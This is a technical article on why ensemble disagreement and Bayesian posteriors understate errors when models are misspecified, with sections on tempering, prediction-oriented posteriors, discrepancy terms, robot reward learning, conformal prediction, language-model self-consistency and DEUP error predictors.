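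These numbers support two criticisms of the ensemble. The first is that it misses part of the variance. Training on several independent samples, as the reference distribution does, could in principle fix this. The second is that it misses the bias, and independent samples do not help with that. The reference distribution covers both sources of variance, but its variance also shrank with more data in the region where its networks shared a large error.

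Jiménez and colleagues tried seven other methods on the same task, including the bootstrap, Monte Carlo dropout, a Gaussian process and three approximations to the posterior of a Bayesian network. With 100 points, the bootstrap's disagreement was 0.006, no better than the deep ensemble's, although one might expect it to detect the variance between datasets. Monte Carlo dropout gave 0.009. They write that every method's estimates fell below the reference, but with 100 points the three Bayesian approximations gave 0.079, 2.1 and 4.2, all above the reference of 0.041. They attribute such high values to a failure to learn the function, which seems plausible because the method that gave 2.1 also overestimated the noise enormously. So ensembles and dropout underestimated the variance on this task, but not every method did.

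They also used 1.2 million New York taxi trips, with the logarithm of trip duration as the outcome. They built the reference distribution by splitting the data into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips and training five networks on each. The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which about 0.0096 came from the random seeds, while the deep ensemble's disagreement was 0.0083. The ensemble's disagreement was below the reference variance on 80% of the test trips according to the text, or 70% according to a figure caption.

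The evidence for inflated noise is weaker on the taxi data. As a stand-in for the true noise, they used the noise estimate of five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. The deep ensemble was trained on 1% of the trips, and its noise estimate differed from the stand-in by only 0.0004 on average, where the noise was about 0.122. The gap was wider where they judged the bias to be high. But the stand-in comes from the same kind of network, so comparing the two estimates cannot reveal errors that both sets of networks share.

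### Can large networks still be misspecified?

One objection to the straight-line example is that we could use a more flexible model. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. If the model class contains a nearly perfect predictor, approximation error almost vanishes, and there seems to be little error left for ensemble disagreement to miss.

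Jiménez and colleagues concede the point about approximation error but point to the estimation bias described earlier. Training on finite data relies on weight decay, dropout or early stopping, which push every ensemble member toward smoother functions in the same way. The members share the resulting error, so it does not appear in their disagreement. Regularisation also lowers the variance, so it can increase the bias while reducing the reported uncertainty.

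The synthetic task shows this happening. Each network had about 30,000 weights to fit a curve of one variable and still missed the oscillations. But this answer applies only to finite samples. The ensemble's average deviation fell by a third when the training set grew from 100 to 500 points, and it should keep falling with enough data and weaker regularisation, whereas the line's error does not. One would have to measure how much estimation bias remains in a very large network with a very large training set, because a small network on a one-dimensional task can't show that.

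The approximation theorem is also only about approximating functions, so it does not support the objection when the network's output has the wrong form, such as a single Gaussian for outcomes with two peaks.

The best evidence for the objection comes from large image classifiers. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) measured bias and variance separately for each test image. Its experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, used 20 networks trained with different starting weights on different bootstrap samples. On correctly classified images, the squared bias was approximately equal to the variance. A regression of the logarithm of one on the logarithm of the other explained about 98% of the variation. If this held everywhere, disagreement between networks would be a good measure of their shared error, even though the shared error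 cancels out of the formula for disagreement.

The match between squared bias and variance does not hold for the misclassified images, where the squared bias exceeded the variance. A warning matters most for these images, and nobody can tell in advance which they are. Across all images, the squared bias is at least roughly as large as the variance, so high disagreement is good evidence of a large error, but the error can also be large when disagreement is low. Chen and colleagues measured bias against each image's given label, so their bias includes any label noise, which is not excess risk. The match was absent in small networks and grew closer as the networks became larger.

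### Disagreement in larger models

Larger networks might also disagree less. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied this disagreement in random feature models, which are networks that keep their random hidden units fixed and train only the last layer. Their models have more features than data points and no regularisation penalty, so each fits its training data exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models is identical to a single model with infinitely many features. The disagreement is the expected squared difference between the predictions of one finite model and this infinite one. It estimates how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, and Dern and colleagues find that in general this matches no standard notion of uncertainty.

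If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the disagreement at any x is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where N is the number of data points and D is the number of features. With 100 data points, going from 200 features to 2,000 divides the disagreement by about 19 but doesn't change the average prediction or its error. In this special case, the disagreement varies across inputs just as the posterior variance of a Gaussian process does, so it at least increases away from the data. With the more realistic features that Dern and colleagues simulated, the disagreement and the posterior variance differed considerably.

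Experiments on networks with all layers trained show a similar pattern. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of 10 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and varied the width of the hidden layers. As the networks became wider, their disagreement fell while their accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing and house numbers, which the networks had never seen. Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages over many different sub-networks internally, so an ensemble of wide networks is like an ensemble of ensembles. To test this effect in explicit ensembles, Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and compared the groups' average predictions. Larger groups disagreed less, but it is still a hypothesis that single wide networks disagree less for the same reason.

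*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses as networks become more complex, but did not determine why. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph, and found that ensemble members disagreed very little even at standard network sizes. The members converged to nearly the same function despite independent starting weights.

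Disagreement can remain useful even when it shrinks. In Kirsch's experiment, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from clothing by their uncertainty, because the uncertainty values shrank but still ranked the inputs similarly. Kirsch also cites a study in which this ability got much worse for similar networks trained on colour photographs. A program that passes a case to a human whenever disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold would pass on fewer and fewer cases as its networks grew, whether or not they made fewer mistakes. How much disagreement shrinks as networks grow depends on the setting. In the taxi experiment, networks with 10 hidden layers of 300 units still varied more between seeds than between datasets.

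### Repeated samples from one language model

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Many systems sample several answers and treat agreement among them as a sign that the answer is right. Semantic entropy, a common measure of agreement, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. All the samples come from the same weights, so they share even more than the members of an ensemble do, and any mistake built into those weights can appear in every answer.

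*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a model asked what a third divided by a half is. The correct answer is two-thirds, but the model took "a third" to mean 3, divided it by 0.5 and answered 6. The sampled answers contained the same mistake, so the semantic entropy was zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong first choice. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The share of errors that disagreement between samples cannot detect therefore rose with model size.

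Tan and colleagues also used the AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. They selected the self-consistent errors for having no disagreement, so the low scores are close to inevitable and the trend with model size is more informative.

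*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) did not select the errors in this way. Its 53 participants, from a graduate course, drew 50 answers per question from three models of the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025. Agreement correlated weakly with correctness in every comparison, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The next smaller model's answers agreed less often and were about as accurate. Some of this agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions, which is also a shared error.

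The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may be part of the cause. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the raw models and 0.51 for models trained to follow instructions. In 68% of the cases where the trained models were confidently wrong, they gave the same made-up name or fact in all 10 new samples.

Step-by-step reasoning also makes errors more alike. To separate the effect of reasoning from differences in model size and training, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. The probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was higher with reasoning in all 10 comparisons,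 typically by about 0.13. On the science questions that Ding used, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model.

Reasoning also prevented many errors, reducing the proportion of problems with fewer than half the answers correct from 37% to 14% on average. This could have made the comparison misleading if the remaining problems were of a different kind, but the result was nearly the same when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The mistakes that remained with reasoning were therefore harder to detect by sampling again.

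Answers from a different model are a better check, because its errors have partly different causes. Tan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter model from another company made self-consistent errors. But models from different companies can still share errors. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that two smaller models from Anthropic chose the same wrong options as the GPT models more often than chance would explain. Coincidences are more likely on four-option questions than on open ones, but Ding's test accounted for how often each model chose each option. The models may share errors because they learn from much of the same text.

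## Repairs that do not train an error predictor

Comparing models from one class cannot reveal an error that they all share. A repair therefore has to enlarge the class or compare predictions with outcomes. Researchers have proposed several repairs that do this without training a second model on the errors. The mildest keeps the class and gives the data less weight.

### Tempering the likelihood

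A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below 1:

π_w(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) p(y | θ)^w

With w = 0.5, 100 observations narrow the posterior about as much as 50 would under Bayes' rule. For the straight line with Gaussian noise and a flat prior, the posterior keeps the same centre, and its standard deviation grows by a factor of 1/√w at every x.

| x | Error of the best line | Ordinary posterior, 100 points | w = 0.1 | w = 0.0009 |
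|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.333 |
| 0.577 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.471 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.667 |

The last column uses the w that makes the standard deviation at x = 1 equal to the error there. The match at x = 0 is a coincidence, and at x = 0.577, where the line is exactly right, the posterior is very wide. No choice of w can fix this, because w rescales the whole posterior without changing its shape. With w = 0.0009, 100 observations together count for less than a tenth of one observation. With 10,000 points, matching the error at x = 1 would require w = 0.000009.

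Tempering can also be read as a change to the noise model. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) points out that the tempered posterior of one model is the ordinary posterior of another with a different likelihood. For Gaussian noise, w = 0.1 gives the same posterior over lines as raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.1, which is almost exactly the value that fitting the noise variance along with the line would have given. The two models still predict new outcomes differently, because the tempered one adds a noise variance of only 0.01.

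There are many rules for choosing w. Jewson lists some that match the information in an experiment, some that imitate the bootstrap and some that aim for correct coverage over repeated samples. Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, picks the w for which parameters drawn from the posterior best predict the next observation. It scores each draw separately, so bad curves score badly even if their mixture has a good log loss.

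*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a formula for the w that brings the tempered posterior closest to a Gaussian with the sandwich covariance. In the paper's numerical examples, using this w tended to reduce undercoverage. But as Jewson notes, one number cannot in general match that covariance for every parameter. In the straight-line example, the right w is 0.10 for the line's height at x = 0 and 0.073 for its height at x = 1. Even a perfect match would give a correct interval only for the best line, not for the true mean.

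Some rules for choosing w can get no information about it from the data. A posterior predictive check simulates new datasets from the fitted model and measures how unusual the real data look among them. Zafar and Nicholls proposed in 2024 to choose w with such a check. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a Gaussian linear model with known noise variance, their check gives the same p-value for every w. If the variance is unknown and has the standard reference prior, the p-value does not depend on the data, so the data cannot affect the choice of w.

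Tempering also changes predictions little. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove, without assuming the model is correct, that once the posterior has concentrated, every w in a fixed positive range gives nearly the same predictive distribution. When they varied w from 0.01 to 100 in a simulation with 1,000 repeated datasets, predictive performance barely changed. With 10,000 points in the straight-line example, lowering w from 1 to 0.1 raises the predictive standard deviation at x = 1 from 0.1000 to 0.1002. The choice of w can matter more in small samples. After three tosses that all came up tails, a very large w makes the model predict tails on every future toss, and any moderate w does better.

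Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found a case that seems to contradict this. They simulated a regression with three inputs and gave the model only two of them, so the leftover variance was 2, while the model's noise variance was fixed at 1. SafeBayes chose a roughly constant w, but cross-validation of the log predictive density chose a w that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. With the noise variance fixed, the predictions could be wide enough only if the posterior was wide, and a posterior stays wide only if w falls as fast as n grows. McLatchie and colleagues' theorem does not cover a w that falls this fast. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior has the same behaviour by design. It conditions on the data being close to what the model would generate, which in large samples is approximately tempering with w = c/(c + n),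 so the data never count for more than c observations. The analyst has to choose c, which amounts to specifying in advance how wrong the model is.

### Choosing a mixture by its predictions

The ordinary posterior collapses because its objective scores each parameter's log loss separately and then averages the scores over q, the distribution over parameters. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, keep the penalty for distance from the prior but move the average inside the logarithm, so that the best q minimises

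(1/n) Σ −log E_q[ p(yᵢ | θ) ] + D(q ‖ π)/n

The objective now scores q by how well its mixture predicts the data. The mixture still collapses to a single parameter if that parameter describes the data correctly, but if two parameters each explain part of the data, the best q keeps both, however large the sample. The general version replaces the logarithm with any proper scoring rule, a loss that the true distribution minimises on average.

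In McLatchie and colleagues' Gaussian example, the model has an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1. One test dataset has 1,000 points, each drawn from a Gaussian centred at 2 with probability 0.8 or from one centred at −2 with probability 0.2, both with standard deviation 1. The ordinary posterior settles on the overall mean, 1.2, which is not near the centre of either group. Its 95% predictive interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.2 and contains only 72% of outcomes, and more data will not change that. The best mixture puts a weight of 0.8 on θ = 2 and 0.2 on θ = −2, which reproduces the true distribution exactly. McLatchie and colleagues ran the comparison with a different scoring rule for both methods, and the prediction-oriented posterior found the two groups while the ordinary posterior stayed on a single peak.

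Their main theorem has three cases. When the model is correct, the new posterior predicts about as well as the old one. When some mixture predicts better than any single model, the new posterior predicts strictly better than the old one in large enough samples. When some mixture equals the truth, the predictions converge to the truth, and this is the only case in which they prove that the predictive intervals have the right coverage. The spread over parameters comes from outcomes, so it can reflect a misfit that the ordinary posterior does not.

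A mixture is still limited by its members. If we mix straight lines with fixed weights, their average is also a straight line, so for the parabola its squared error is still at least 0.089 on average. The spread of the lines can grow toward the ends of the range, but it cannot be large at x = 0 and x = 1 and vanish at x = 0.577, because the variance of a symmetric mixture changes linearly with x². The stated uncertainty would match the error better overall, but it would not show where the line is right.

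The choice of score also matters, because the guarantee of better predictions applies to the score used to build the posterior. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, a mixture of wiggly curves had an excellent log loss but a poor mean. An objective that rewards mixtures for good log loss does not penalize the poor mean.

The largest test used about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. A regression with 21 parameters predicted each object's redshift, the stretching of its light, from its brightness in several colours. Redshifts have a long upper tail that the model's Gaussian noise cannot represent, and the ordinary predictive intervals were overconfident at levels above 90%. The prediction-oriented intervals had much better coverage across ten cross-validation folds.

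Another example is harder to interpret. A logistic regression of success on distance for 5,988 golf putts gave a posterior with two peaks, and McLatchie and colleagues suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But each putt is a single success or failure, so mixing two groups' curves only changes the average success rate at each distance. The two peaks may just mean that the logistic curve has the wrong shape. Gelman and Nolan, who published the data in 2002, fitted them with a model based on the geometry of aiming, without dividing golfers into groups.

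Computation is the main practical obstacle. The posterior has no closed form, and each new observation requires solving the whole problem again. McLatchie and colleagues approximate the posterior with a set of interacting particles, from 16 to 256 in their experiments. They say that naive versions are infeasible in high dimensions, which rules out large neural networks for now.

### Adding a term for the model's error

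In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed writing the model's error into the model. Their setting was the calibration of computer simulations, where η(x, θ) is the simulator's output and θ contains physical constants to be estimated. Leaving out a scale factor, they assumed

y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

and gave the discrepancy δ a Gaussian process prior. The analyst infers θ and δ together. This enlarges the hypothesis class from a few curves to nearly any smooth curve, so the posterior no longer has to be certain of a bad fit.

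The data constrain only the sum of η and δ. If η is the straight line a + bx and the truth is x², then δ(x) = x² − a − bx gives a perfect fit for every a and b. Unlimited data would determine the parabola but not how to divide it between the line and the discrepancy. The prior on δ determines that division. It typically favours small, smooth functions, but few people have a reason to believe that a simulator's errors are small and smooth.

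This hardly matters for predictions within the range of the data, where the sum is well determined, but it does matter when θ has a physical meaning or when someone extrapolates. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with mean zero returns to zero, so the forecast is just the simulator's output at whatever θ the prior gave the most weight.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) tested discrepancy terms on an imaginary machine. Their simulator assumes that output is proportional to effort, leaving out friction, which takes a growing share as effort increases. Without a discrepancy term, the posterior concentrated on an efficiency that was too low. A discrepancy term with a vague prior did not solve the problem. The estimate became reliable when they added what an engineer would know about friction, for example that it is zero at zero effort and only reduces output, but extrapolation remained difficult.

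White and colleagues put the correction inside the simulator's equations instead of adding it to the output. They modeled a contaminant spreading through porous ground with simplified equations that leave out some of the physics, and fitted the correction and the physical parameters together using a prediction-oriented objective. This gave better predictive uncertainty and less biased parameter estimates than standard inference. A correction inside the equations has to obey the rest of the physics, which should make extrapolation safer, but White and colleagues say such corrections rarely remove the misspecification entirely.

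### Noise as an alarm in robot learning

A model that learns its own noise level absorbs its errors into the noise. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used this as a warning signal for robots in two papers, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* in 2018 and a longer journal version in 2020. Their robot arm carries objects near a person, who corrects it by demonstrating a movement or by pushing the arm. The robot assumes that the person wants to minimise a cost θᵀΦ(ξ), where ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) lists features such as height above the table, and θ contains their unknown weights. If the person cares about a feature not on the list, no value of θ gives the right cost.

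The standard model of an imperfect person makes cheap trajectories exponentially more likely:

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β θᵀΦ(ξ)) / ∫ exp(−β θᵀΦ(ξ′)) dξ′

The number β measures how consistently the person's behaviour follows the cost. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely. Earlier methods fixed β and inferred only θ. Bobu and colleagues infer both, by updating a joint belief b after each demonstration:

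b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) b(θ, β)

Suppose a robot can represent only two objectives, preferring high paths and preferring low ones. The person cares only about keeping the arm away from a laptop, and happens to choose the higher of two paths 6 times out of 10. Suppose also that the two paths' scores differ by 1 under each objective. With β fixed at 2, the robot infers odds of 55 to 1 that the person prefers high paths. But the ten choices are about ten times as probable at β = 0 as they are under the better of the two objectives at β = 2. A robot that can lower β will therefore infer that height does not explain the person's choices.

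For pushes, the robot estimates β by comparing the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A much larger push than necessary suggests that the person was after something else. The robot then updates its weights by

θ_new = θ − α r [ Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path) ]

where α is a step size and r is the probability, given the estimated β, that the push concerned a feature the robot knows. When r is near zero the robot still moves out of the way, but it learns almost nothing from the push.

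A low β under every θ can mean either that an objective is missing or that the person is clumsy, and the formula alone is not enough to distinguish the two. A missing objective can also fail to produce a low β. If the laptop always stands under the low path, avoiding it looks the same as preferring height, and the robot will infer a high β and the wrong objective. That error would appear only after someone moved the laptop.

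The next step is to find the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had the robot ask for help when β was low. The person guides the arm from positions where the missing feature is strong to positions where it is weak. A network learns the feature from these movements, and the robot adds it to its list, which enlarges the hypothesis class. This works because the person knows what is missing and can demonstrate it.

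The straight line's inflated noise estimate can give the same kind of warning, but only if the analyst knows from the instrument's specifications how large the noise should be.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction accepts the model as it is and measures its errors on fresh data. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, describes it as learning a rule from calibration data about how badly true outcomes usually fit the predictions. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

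1. Divide the data in two, and train the predictor f on one part.
2. On the n points in the other part, compute the scores |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the score that ranks (n + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration points and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new point comes from the same source as the calibration points, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and ties can only raise that chance. This argument does not depend on f, so the guarantee holds for a straight line, a neural network or a random guess, although a bad predictor's large errors make the intervals wide.

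However, the 90% coverage is an average over inputs. For the best line through the parabola, a large calibration set gives a q of about 0.50, so the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.83 at every x. It contains nearly all outcomes at x = 0.577 and about 95% at x = 0, but only about 5% at x = 1, so it is almost always wrong for someone who needs predictions only near x = 1.

We would prefer 90% coverage at each x, but Hüllermeier notes that estimates for individual cases have theoretical limits, citing 2021 work by Barber, Candès and colleagues. That work builds on earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. It shows that if the inputs are continuous, a method that guarantees coverage at almost every input for every possible distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length. A finite sample will almost never contain the exact x in question, so outcomes in a tiny region around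 x could take any values without affecting the data. An interval that is valid in every such case has to include every possible outcome.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this if we raise its target to 1 − αδ, and they showed that no method can do substantially better. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 5%, the target becomes 99.5%. In the straight-line example, this raises q from 0.50 to about 0.76 at every x, including where the line is exactly right.

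These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but methods can still do well when errors vary smoothly with x, as they do here. An analyst can calibrate separately within a few groups chosen in advance, or divide each score by an estimate of the typical error at that input, so that the intervals widen where the errors are larger. The second option needs an error predictor. If its training data exclude the calibration points, a poor predictor makes the intervals wider but does not reduce their average coverage.

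### The part that needs the true distribution

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give a formula that contains both the usual uncertainty measures and the error they leave out. They start from subjective risk, which reverses the usual roles: outcomes come from the model, and the loss falls on the true distribution p for having predicted them. Let qₘ be the prediction of ensemble member m at some input and q̄ the average prediction. Under log loss, the subjective risk averaged over members is

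D(q̄ ‖ p) + average of D(qₘ ‖ q̄) + average entropy of qₘ

The last two terms are the disagreement and the noise estimate that ensembles already provide. Alamri and colleagues call the first term grounding. It is large when the model assigns high probability to outcomes that rarely happen. Under squared loss, it is the squared distance between the average prediction and the true mean. This is the shared error that cancels out of an ensemble's disagreement.

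The paper then applies the idea to the best model in a class, q\*. With unlimited data and perfect training, the difference between its subjective risk and that of the true distribution is its grounding plus an uncertainty gap, the model's average entropy minus the true one. A nonzero uncertainty gap proves that the class is misspecified, but a misspecified class can also have a gap of zero. For example, if the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.3, the two entropies are equal. For the straight line under squared loss, variance replaces entropy. With the noise variance fixed at its true value of 0.01, the gap is zero and the grounding is 0.089.

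Alamri and colleagues computed all of these terms in a simulated classification task with a curved boundary, averaging over 100 runs. For a logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries, the grounding and the uncertainty gap levelled off above zero as the data grew. Neural networks with one or two hidden units had the same problem. With 20,000 training points, the problem disappeared as the networks became wider. More data would not have removed the small networks' extra uncertainty, so a standard analysis would have classified it as noise. With only 200 points, the widest networks were overconfident and their grounding grew again, so the most confident network was not the closest to the truth.

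They could do this only because they had defined the true distribution themselves. If every member of an ensemble gives an event a probability of 0.9, the grounding is zero when the true probability is 0.9 and 1.76 when it is 0.1. No calculation on the predictions can distinguish the two cases, but observed outcomes can. When inputs are continuous, however, each input rarely has more than one observed outcome, so estimating the error there requires using outcomes from other inputs and assuming something about how errors vary between them.

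## How DEUP trains an error predictor on held-out data

Regression is the usual way to carry information from observed inputs to new ones, and DEUP applies it to losses. One model, the main predictor, makes the predictions. A second model, the error predictor, estimates how large the main predictor's loss will be at each input. Lahlou and colleagues released the method in 2021 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. For a fixed training set it has four steps:

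1. Train the main predictor f on one part of the data.
2. For each example (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the held-out part, compute the loss lᵢ = loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).
3. Train the error predictor e on the pairs (xᵢ, lᵢ) by minimising the average of (lᵢ − e(xᵢ))².
4. For a new input x, report u(x) = e(x) − a(x), where a(x) is an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty.

The noise estimate a(x) can come, for example, from an instrument's known margin of error. If no such estimate is available, setting a(x) to zero makes u(x) an estimate of the whole point-wise risk, which is an upper limit on the excess risk. The method needs only the main predictor's predictions, so that predictor can be a neural network, a set of decision trees or a handwritten formula.

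### Why the regression recovers the risk

Fix an input x and let L be the main predictor's loss there, which is random because the outcome is random. For any number e,

E[ (L − e)² | X = x ] = Var(L | X = x) + (R(f, x) − e)²

The first term does not depend on e, so the best choice is e(x) = R(f, x), the point-wise risk. With enough held-out data and a flexible enough error predictor, e(x) approaches R(f, x) and, if a(x) is right, u(x) approaches the excess risk.

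This estimate includes bias because every loss compares a prediction with an actual outcome. An error shared by all members of an ensemble therefore counts toward their losses, even though it doesn't affect their disagreement. The losses don't show what caused an error, so a large u(x) is a reason to look for a better model or more data, but it doesn't show which would help.

The squared error in step 3 also matters, because minimising the absolute error would give the median loss instead of the mean. If the main model predicts the true mean exactly and the noise is Gaussian, the median squared loss is less than half the mean. In several experiments, Lahlou and colleagues trained the error predictor on the logarithm of the loss, because the losses ranged over several orders of magnitude. Converting a predicted logarithm back to a loss gives the geometric mean of the losses, which in the same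 Gaussian case is only 0.28 times the ordinary mean. The two means nearly agree where bias dominates the loss, so training on logarithms shrinks the estimate by different factors at different inputs, although it may still rank the inputs well.

### Why the losses must be held out

A model partly fits the noise in its training outcomes, so its losses on those examples are smaller than its losses on new ones. Suppose we fit a polynomial with 50 coefficients to 100 points by least squares, the true curve is a polynomial of this kind, and the noise variance is 0.01. The average squared error is 0.005 on the training outcomes and 0.015 on new outcomes at the same 100 inputs. A network that memorises its training set has zero training loss, so an error predictor trained on those losses would return zero everywhere.

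The difference between training errors and errors on new data depends on how flexible the main predictor is. A straight line has only two coefficients, so with 100 points the two are almost equally large, and the training errors show the line's bias clearly. Held-out losses matter much more for large networks.

Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training the main predictor. Cross-validation reduces this problem. The analyst divides the data into several parts, trains a separate model with each part left out in turn, and records each model's losses on the part left out. Every example then has a held-out loss, and the analyst can train the final main predictor on all the data. But the recorded losses come from models trained on less data than the final one, so they may not match its errors exactly.

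### The error predictor for the straight line

For the best line through the parabola, the average held-out loss at x is

0.01 + (x² − 1/3)² = x⁴ − 0.667x² + 0.121

A fourth-degree polynomial regression in x can learn this curve exactly, but a straight-line error predictor cannot. Subtracting the known noise variance of 0.01 from the curve leaves the squared bias. The table also gives the estimate's approximate standard error when the regression is trained on 100 held-out points and, for comparison, the bootstrap disagreement from earlier.

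| x | Average held-out loss | After subtracting 0.01 | Standard error, 100 held-out points | Bootstrap disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 0.577 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.444 | 0.054 | 0.0055 |

With only 100 held-out points, the error predictor detects the large errors at x = 0 and x = 1 and gives an estimate near zero where the line is right. At x = 0.577 the estimate will be negative about half the time, although an excess risk never is. Lahlou and colleagues saw negative values in an experiment of their own and recommend clipping them in practice. (An analyst with these 100 points could also use them to find a better curve than the line.)

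More held-out data shrinks the standard errors in the table but not the estimates at x = 0 and x = 1. The line's posterior, by contrast, narrows at every x.

Lahlou and colleagues give a similar demonstration with the Gaussian process that was overconfident in the gap between its training points. They kept this model rather than refitting it with the five new points, and measured its squared errors at those points. They then trained an error predictor to predict the model's expected squared error at an input from its variance there. The resulting uncertainty was large in the gap. Five points are enough because the error predictor only has to learn how to rescale a variance that is already higher where the errors are larger.

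### Measuring whether an uncertainty estimate is useful

With real data, nobody knows the true risk at each input, so researchers compare uncertainty estimates with observed losses. One measure is the Spearman rank correlation. It replaces each estimate and each loss by its position when sorted from smallest to largest. If there are n inputs without ties, and dᵢ is the difference between the two positions of input i, the rank correlation is

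1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With four inputs and the last two swapped, it is 0.8. It depends only on the order, so dividing every estimate by 1,000 leaves it the same. A good rank correlation therefore supports using the estimates to choose which cases to check first, but not to set the width of an interval.

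Another common test is whether a model is less certain about inputs of a kind it has never seen. The usual score is again the AUROC, which here measures how well the uncertainty estimate separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones. It ignores the order within each group, so an estimate of 1 for every unfamiliar input and 0 for every familiar one has a perfect AUROC but doesn't help find the unfamiliar inputs with the largest errors.

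### Unfamiliar images

Lahlou and colleagues used both measures to test DEUP on image recognition. The main predictor was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. The network's class probabilities did not have to add up to one, so it could give all ten classes a low probability. For a house number, the correct output was zero for every class.

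An error predictor trained only on familiar photographs would have had no examples of how the network fails on unfamiliar ones. Lahlou and colleagues created these examples without using any house numbers. They trained five versions of the network, each on eight of the ten classes, and treated the other two as unfamiliar, so that each class was left out once. They trained the error predictor on the losses of these five networks, then trained the final main predictor on all ten classes. They set a(x) to zero because measuring how often people disagree about the labels would have required a separate study.

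The error predictor took three features as input rather than the image itself: an estimate of how typical the image was of the training data; a variance from DUE, a method that puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network; and a bit that recorded whether the image had been in the training set. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | Rank correlation with the loss on SVHN | AUROC, SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
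|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 networks | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the errors better than the ensemble did, and the difference was larger than the variation between seeds. It was no better than the ensemble at separating house numbers from familiar photographs. With a larger, 50-layer network, the rank correlation was 0.465 for DEUP and 0.401 for the ensemble. DEUP also had the highest rank correlation on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, for every type of corruption tested, including blur and noise. Training DEUP took about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks.

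The error predictor's rank correlation depended on its input features. When it received only the image, as in the basic algorithm, the correlation was 0.352, below the ensemble's 0.381. Adding the image to the typicality and variance features lowered the correlation from 0.419 to 0.382. The DUE variance alone reached 0.378, so most of the final 0.426 was available without an error predictor. This experiment is therefore better evidence for using observed losses to combine and correct existing uncertainty estimates than for predicting losses directly from raw inputs.

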